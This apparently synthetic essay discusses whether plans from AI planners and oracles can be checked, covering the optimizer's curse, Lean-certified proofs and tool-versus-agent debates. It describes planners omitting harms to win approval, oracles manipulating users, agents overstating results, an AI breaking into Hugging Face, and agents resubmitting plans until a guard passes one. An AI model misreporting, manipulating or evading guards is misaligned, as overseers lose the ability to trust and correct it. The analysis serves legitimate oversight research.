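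Chess programs show a summary of their analysis, usually the sequence they expect if both sides play their best moves. The reader can see that White wins a bishop at the end. But the recommendation is sound only if White also has a good answer to everything else Black might try. If Black has three turns with 30 legal moves at each, there are 27,000 possible defences, and the summary covers one. A report on a company merger can have the same gap. It may list sensible steps in order but leave out what happens if the regulator objects or a rival makes a higher bid, even though the plan's success depends on it.

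Yudkowsky expected users to respond by demanding an understandable plan. But a planner needs a way to score its reports before it can write good ones, and he argued that the obvious scores go wrong. If the score is the accuracy of what users believe about the future, a planner can score well by making a grim prediction come true. Viliam_Bur, a commenter, imagined a patient who asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct. If the score is the goodness of the outcome, the planner may tell users something false because believing it leads them to do what the planner rates as good. If the score is the users' happiness, the planner could raise it by persuading them to take drugs.

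Requiring approval can also give a planner a reason to leave harms out of its report. Suppose a dam would be worth 10 points to a region, even after counting the harm to two villages that would have to move. The council approves the dam 40% of the time if the report mentions the villages and 90% of the time if it doesn't. A planner scored on approvals will prefer to leave the villages out. So will one that aims for the best results, since it can expect 9 points from the shorter report and only 4 from the full one.

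Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a later work by the engineer who proposed molecular assemblers, argued that good advice does not have to involve this kind of manipulation. Designers can score a plan by its results on the assumption that people carry it out. The two rules look like this:

- results after reporting: P(approval | report) × U(plan)
- results if carried out: U(plan)

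Under the lower rule the dam is worth 10 points whichever report the council reads, so the planner gains nothing by either leaving out the villages or mentioning them. Designers would therefore still need a separate test of whether a report is complete. Drexler also accepted that competition might favour systems with perversely appealing messages. For example, a consultancy whose AI lists every drawback could easily lose clients to one whose AI leaves some out.

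Karnofsky replied to such worries that Google Maps has no reason to trick anyone. Its display follows fixed instructions and doesn't try to maximise anything. That is a good answer for software whose reporting code people wrote by hand, but a much weaker one for language models, because developers train the model that writes the report, partly on people's ratings of its answers. The agents' write-ups in Epoch AI's test overstated their results, and participants in the persuasion experiments mostly could not tell false claims from true ones.

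### Why the top plan looks better than it is

A planner can also mislead its users simply by choosing the plan with the highest rating, even if there is no flaw in how it writes reports. Suppose each rating is the plan's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ratings are then right on average, but the top plan's rating is too high on average, because a plan can come top through a lucky error as well as by being good.

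The ratings have a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41). The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the top rating is typically 1.41 × 1.54 ≈ 2.2 above average. Because value and error vary equally, half of that excess is error on average, and the plan is overrated by about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, the highest draw is about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, and the overrating grows to about 2.3.

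| Plans compared | Rating of the top plan | Its true value | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is fairly harmless here because the chosen plan keeps getting better as the search grows, and a user who knows the two spreads can correct for it by halving the rating.

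A longer search becomes dangerous if a few worthless plans always get the top rating. Suppose one plan in 1,000 does, perhaps because it exploits a mistake in the world model. A search through ten plans has a 1% chance of including one, and the plan it chooses is worth 1.1 on average. With 100 plans, the chance rises to 10%, but the average value still improves to 1.6. With 1,000, the chance is 63% and the average falls to 0.8. With 10,000, the planner almost always picks a worthless plan. Beyond some point, a longer search makes the result worse, and the ratings don't reveal this because they only go up. Ataraxos lost most of its strength in a similar way when its search could exploit its own network's errors.

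A second opinion helps to the extent that its errors differ from the planner's. If the planner rates its favourite of 1,000 ordinary plans at 4.6, a reviewer whose errors were unrelated would rate that plan 2.3 on average, and the gap would be a useful warning. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer would rate it 3.4. A reviewer who shared all the planner's errors would also rate it 4.6. People who know a plan only from the planner's own report are probably closer to sharing all its errors than they realise.

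### When a computer checks the answer

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can confirm in seconds that three numbers add up to zero, however long it took to pick them out of a million. Formal proofs make checking easier even for mathematics that nobody could check by hand, because a computer can verify each step.

In November 2026 a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a large body of data with exponentially fewer reads of that data than an ordinary computer needs. Lean certified the proof, and Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through it and understood it, which is as good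 a check as any kind of AI output currently gets.

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, announced in October 2026, shows how much work can remain even with a formal proof. 4 gravitons' physics blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains the background. In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use well-tested approximations of it, but nobody had proved that the exact quantum version makes mathematical sense. OpenAI's models proved this for the pure theory, which contains force carriers but no matter. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, which concerns the mass of the theory's lightest particle, was still open in late November.

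OpenAI took the proof to David Gross, a Nobel laureate who had made an important discovery about Yang–Mills theory, and he assembled a committee of five. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the description of the problem with Witten in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. The committee began with the Lean version because the written one ran to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026).

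*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) accepted the result but reported two faults. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. Such a theorem can show that a theory meets a list of requirements, but if the list is too short, a different theory might meet it too. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. Proper credit matters for checking as well as for fairness, because reviewers can use citations to find out which steps are old and who would know whether they apply.

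After a computer had checked whether the proof was valid, the five experts spent their time on whether it proved the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains why that is hard to judge. Its example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little damage, since nobody can prove a false statement in Lean, but a statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous.

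In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built a flawed formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is so short that it makes a good test of a reader's attention. A Lean version might ask for primes *p* and *q* with (p + q) − n = 0. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass the test for 20 and every larger even number. Karazoupis used a similar trick, and six separate proof-checking programs accepted the result. An ordinary calculation showed that his pair of primes had the wrong sum for 999,997 of the 999,998 even numbers he tried.

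Accidental mismatches are common enough to matter. By Xena's count, 290 of the results that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume so.

Formal proof still greatly reduces how much a person has to read. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of a kind of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages. Axiom's AI agents wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. A person reading a line a minute without a break would need 82 years to read them. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions for its meaning,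 and reading those at the same pace would take less than four days. But Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully.

Running the check can be difficult too. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at them. He first isolated the code, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, and then his computer ran out of memory. He could finish only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. An outside reviewer of a planning oracle might also depend on the oracle's owner for the means to review it.

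A valid proof of the right statement may also fail to help its readers understand the result. Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result gave him no understanding. The written version went through routine preliminaries at length, then introduced what he considers the crucial step deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. If a human had written it this way, he would have suspected that something was wrong. Bad writing about a theorem wastes readers' time, but in a plan that no computer can certify, it could make the step that most needs scrutiny just as hard to find.

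### Which tasks allow which check

Few plans can be stated in Lean. The tasks on Yudkowsky's list differ widely in how well their plans can be checked, and the checks are weakest for tasks that depend on other people.

| Check | Tasks that allow it | What it settles | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Inventing an algorithm | Whether the stated theorem is true | Whether it is the theorem they wanted |
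| Laboratory test or trial | Designing a protein, finding a law of nature, inventing a training method, persuading the public | Whether the idea works under the conditions of the test | Effects that nobody tested for |
| Played-out game | Stratego, Diplomacy, simulated crises | Who wins under the rules of the game | Whether the real situation follows those rules |
| Waiting for the outcome | Forecasting ventures | How often the planner was right | Whether the next case is like the earlier ones |
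| None before acting | A real crisis, persuading one official | Nothing | Everything |

Persuasion appears twice because only some kinds of it can be tested in advance. A campaign can try a message on a few hundred voters before sending it to millions, and a laboratory can test a protein many times, because there are always more voters and more copies of the protein. Nobody can rehearse on a regulator whose signature they need, because the first attempt changes what the regulator thinks of them.

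People learn a plan's outcome only after acting on it, so outcomes mainly help them decide whether to trust the planner's later plans. A good record can justify that trust if it covers many similar cases. Suppose 59 plans in a row have turned out well. If each had carried a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of such a run would have been only about 5%, so the risk per plan is probably lower than 5%. Showing in the same way that the risk is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 plans without a disaster. A planner that advises on a few major crises a decade could never build up such a record.

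Large plans usually mix these tasks. A plan for stopping an epidemic might call for a new antibody, a way to make it cheaply, a campaign to get people to accept it, and an agreement with the country that produces a scarce ingredient. Suppose tests have raised confidence in the antibody, the method and the campaign to 95% each, but the agreement has only a 50% chance of being reached. If the four are independent, the plan has a 43% chance of success, and certainty about the first three would raise that only to 50%. A report with test results for three of the four parts would make the plan look much more likely to succeed than it is.

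*Planning is unsolved*, by Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, suggests checking how a planner arrived at its plan, because a reader learns little from the fact that a plan looks promising. A reviewer would ask whether the planner considered the relevant evidence and named what it didn't know. Elicit also has language models generate many scenarios for a clinical trial, such as slow recruitment or unexpected results from a competitor, and then looks for protocols that fail in some of them. This is probably the best available approach for parts of a plan that nobody can test. It would catch, for example, a merger plan that ignores the regulator. But if the model that generates the scenarios has the same blind spots as the planner, it will approve the same bad plans. The planner's written reasoning also may not show how it really chose its plan.

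### Tools, services and agents

Even a check that works well protects people only if they keep using it. Karnofsky thought they would, because displaying a recommendation seemed the natural way for software to work. Yudkowsky replied that people mostly notice the software that interacts with them. Computers move data around in memory without the user's permission, cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In most such cases, human advice is more trouble than it is worth.

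Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that users want results, and advice is only a means to them. Keeping a person in the process also slows it by a larger factor as the AI improves. If an AI takes an hour to produce a plan and a reviewer takes another hour to read it, removing the reviewer doubles the pace. Once the AI needs only a minute, removing the reviewer makes the process 61 times as fast. As an example of where this leads, Gwern cites advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

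Reviewers may also stop checking plans properly long before anyone removes them from the process. People check a tool less carefully the more often it is right, and those who follow directions all day lose the skill they would need to notice a wrong one. An organisation could then keep its approval step for years and get almost no protection from it.

Gwern also argues that agents will think better because they can learn by acting. A system that can choose its own data, run experiments and decide how long to work on a problem should reach better answers than one that can only use what it is given. The experiments with simulated physics support this, since GPT-6 Astra did far better at mechanical puzzles once it could run trials. But those trials took place in a simulator, and an AI can be free to experiment there while still needing permission for anything that affects the world, so the result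 is a weaker argument against tools than it seems.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom raised a different objection to tools, that a powerful search for a plan can produce dangerous methods even if the program has no goals beyond the search. He described an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator (a circuit that produces a regular signal) without a capacitor, a part that seemed essential. Reading the complete design did not show the researchers how it worked, and they at first concluded that it should not work. It did work, because the program had turned the tracks on the circuit board into an aerial that picked up signals from nearby computers.

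He was somewhat more favourable to oracles, since their owners can confine them and check some of their answers with little effort. According to Gwern's summary, his remaining worries included an oracle steering its users toward easy questions, or giving advice that makes the world simpler and therefore easier to predict. Even a perfectly honest oracle would also serve whoever controlled it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler proposed using many AI services, each with a limited task, instead of a single general planner. He argued that together they could do everything a general agent could. To design a bridge, one service might propose structures, another calculate the loads and a third look for ways the bridge could fail, with engineers choosing between the results. The services can compete and criticise one another, and Drexler thought designers could easily keep them from colluding.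 Competition and criticism would help with the optimizer's curse if the services made different mistakes, but three services built on the same language model would probably make many of the same ones.

Drexler also disagreed with Gwern about competition. He thought it gave organisations little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible where decisions are slow anyway. A company that takes a year to build a factory loses little by spending a week reviewing the plan. Drexler's view is much less plausible in a military crisis or a cyberattack, where a week's delay could decide the outcome.

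People still argue about whose prediction held up. Karnofsky's side had a good case in 2023, when the leading chatbots could help with almost any subject but did very little on their own. They were close to general-purpose tools and unlike the agents Yudkowsky's institute had worried about. By late 2026 developers had built agents that ran experiments and wrote most of the leading companies' code, so Gwern was right about where the demand would lead. The risks are now real too. 4 gravitons mentions an AI that broke into the website Hugging Face after someone set it an impossible hacking challenge. A reviewer who saw that step in a written plan could have stopped it without special expertise.

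Karnofsky's technical point has held up better than his forecast. Programmers can still separate the calculation from the action, since the same language model can suggest a change to a program in a chat window or make the change itself. But anyone with access to a good planner can turn it into an agent by connecting its answers to software that carries them out.

The best-known recent attempt to revive the idea tries to keep goals, as well as actions, out of the system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a Scientist AI with two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories, so that its answers reflect how uncertain it is. If two theories fit the data equally well, and a proposed action is harmless under one but has a 10%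 chance of causing a disaster under the other, the Scientist AI would report a 5% risk. A planner that relies on a single theory might report no risk.

Such a system could help scientists directly, but Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guard on agents, which partly answers Gwern. If companies insist on building agents, a Scientist AI could estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm and block the action if that chance exceeds a set limit. It could do this in seconds, so a company would gain far less by removing it than by removing a human reviewer.

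The guard would still face the same selection effect as any other reviewer. Even if it wrongly passed only one dangerous plan in 1,000, an agent that kept revising a dangerous plan until a version passed would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 independent attempts. The guard would therefore protect people much better if a rejection stopped the agent and called in a person than if it let the agent try again.
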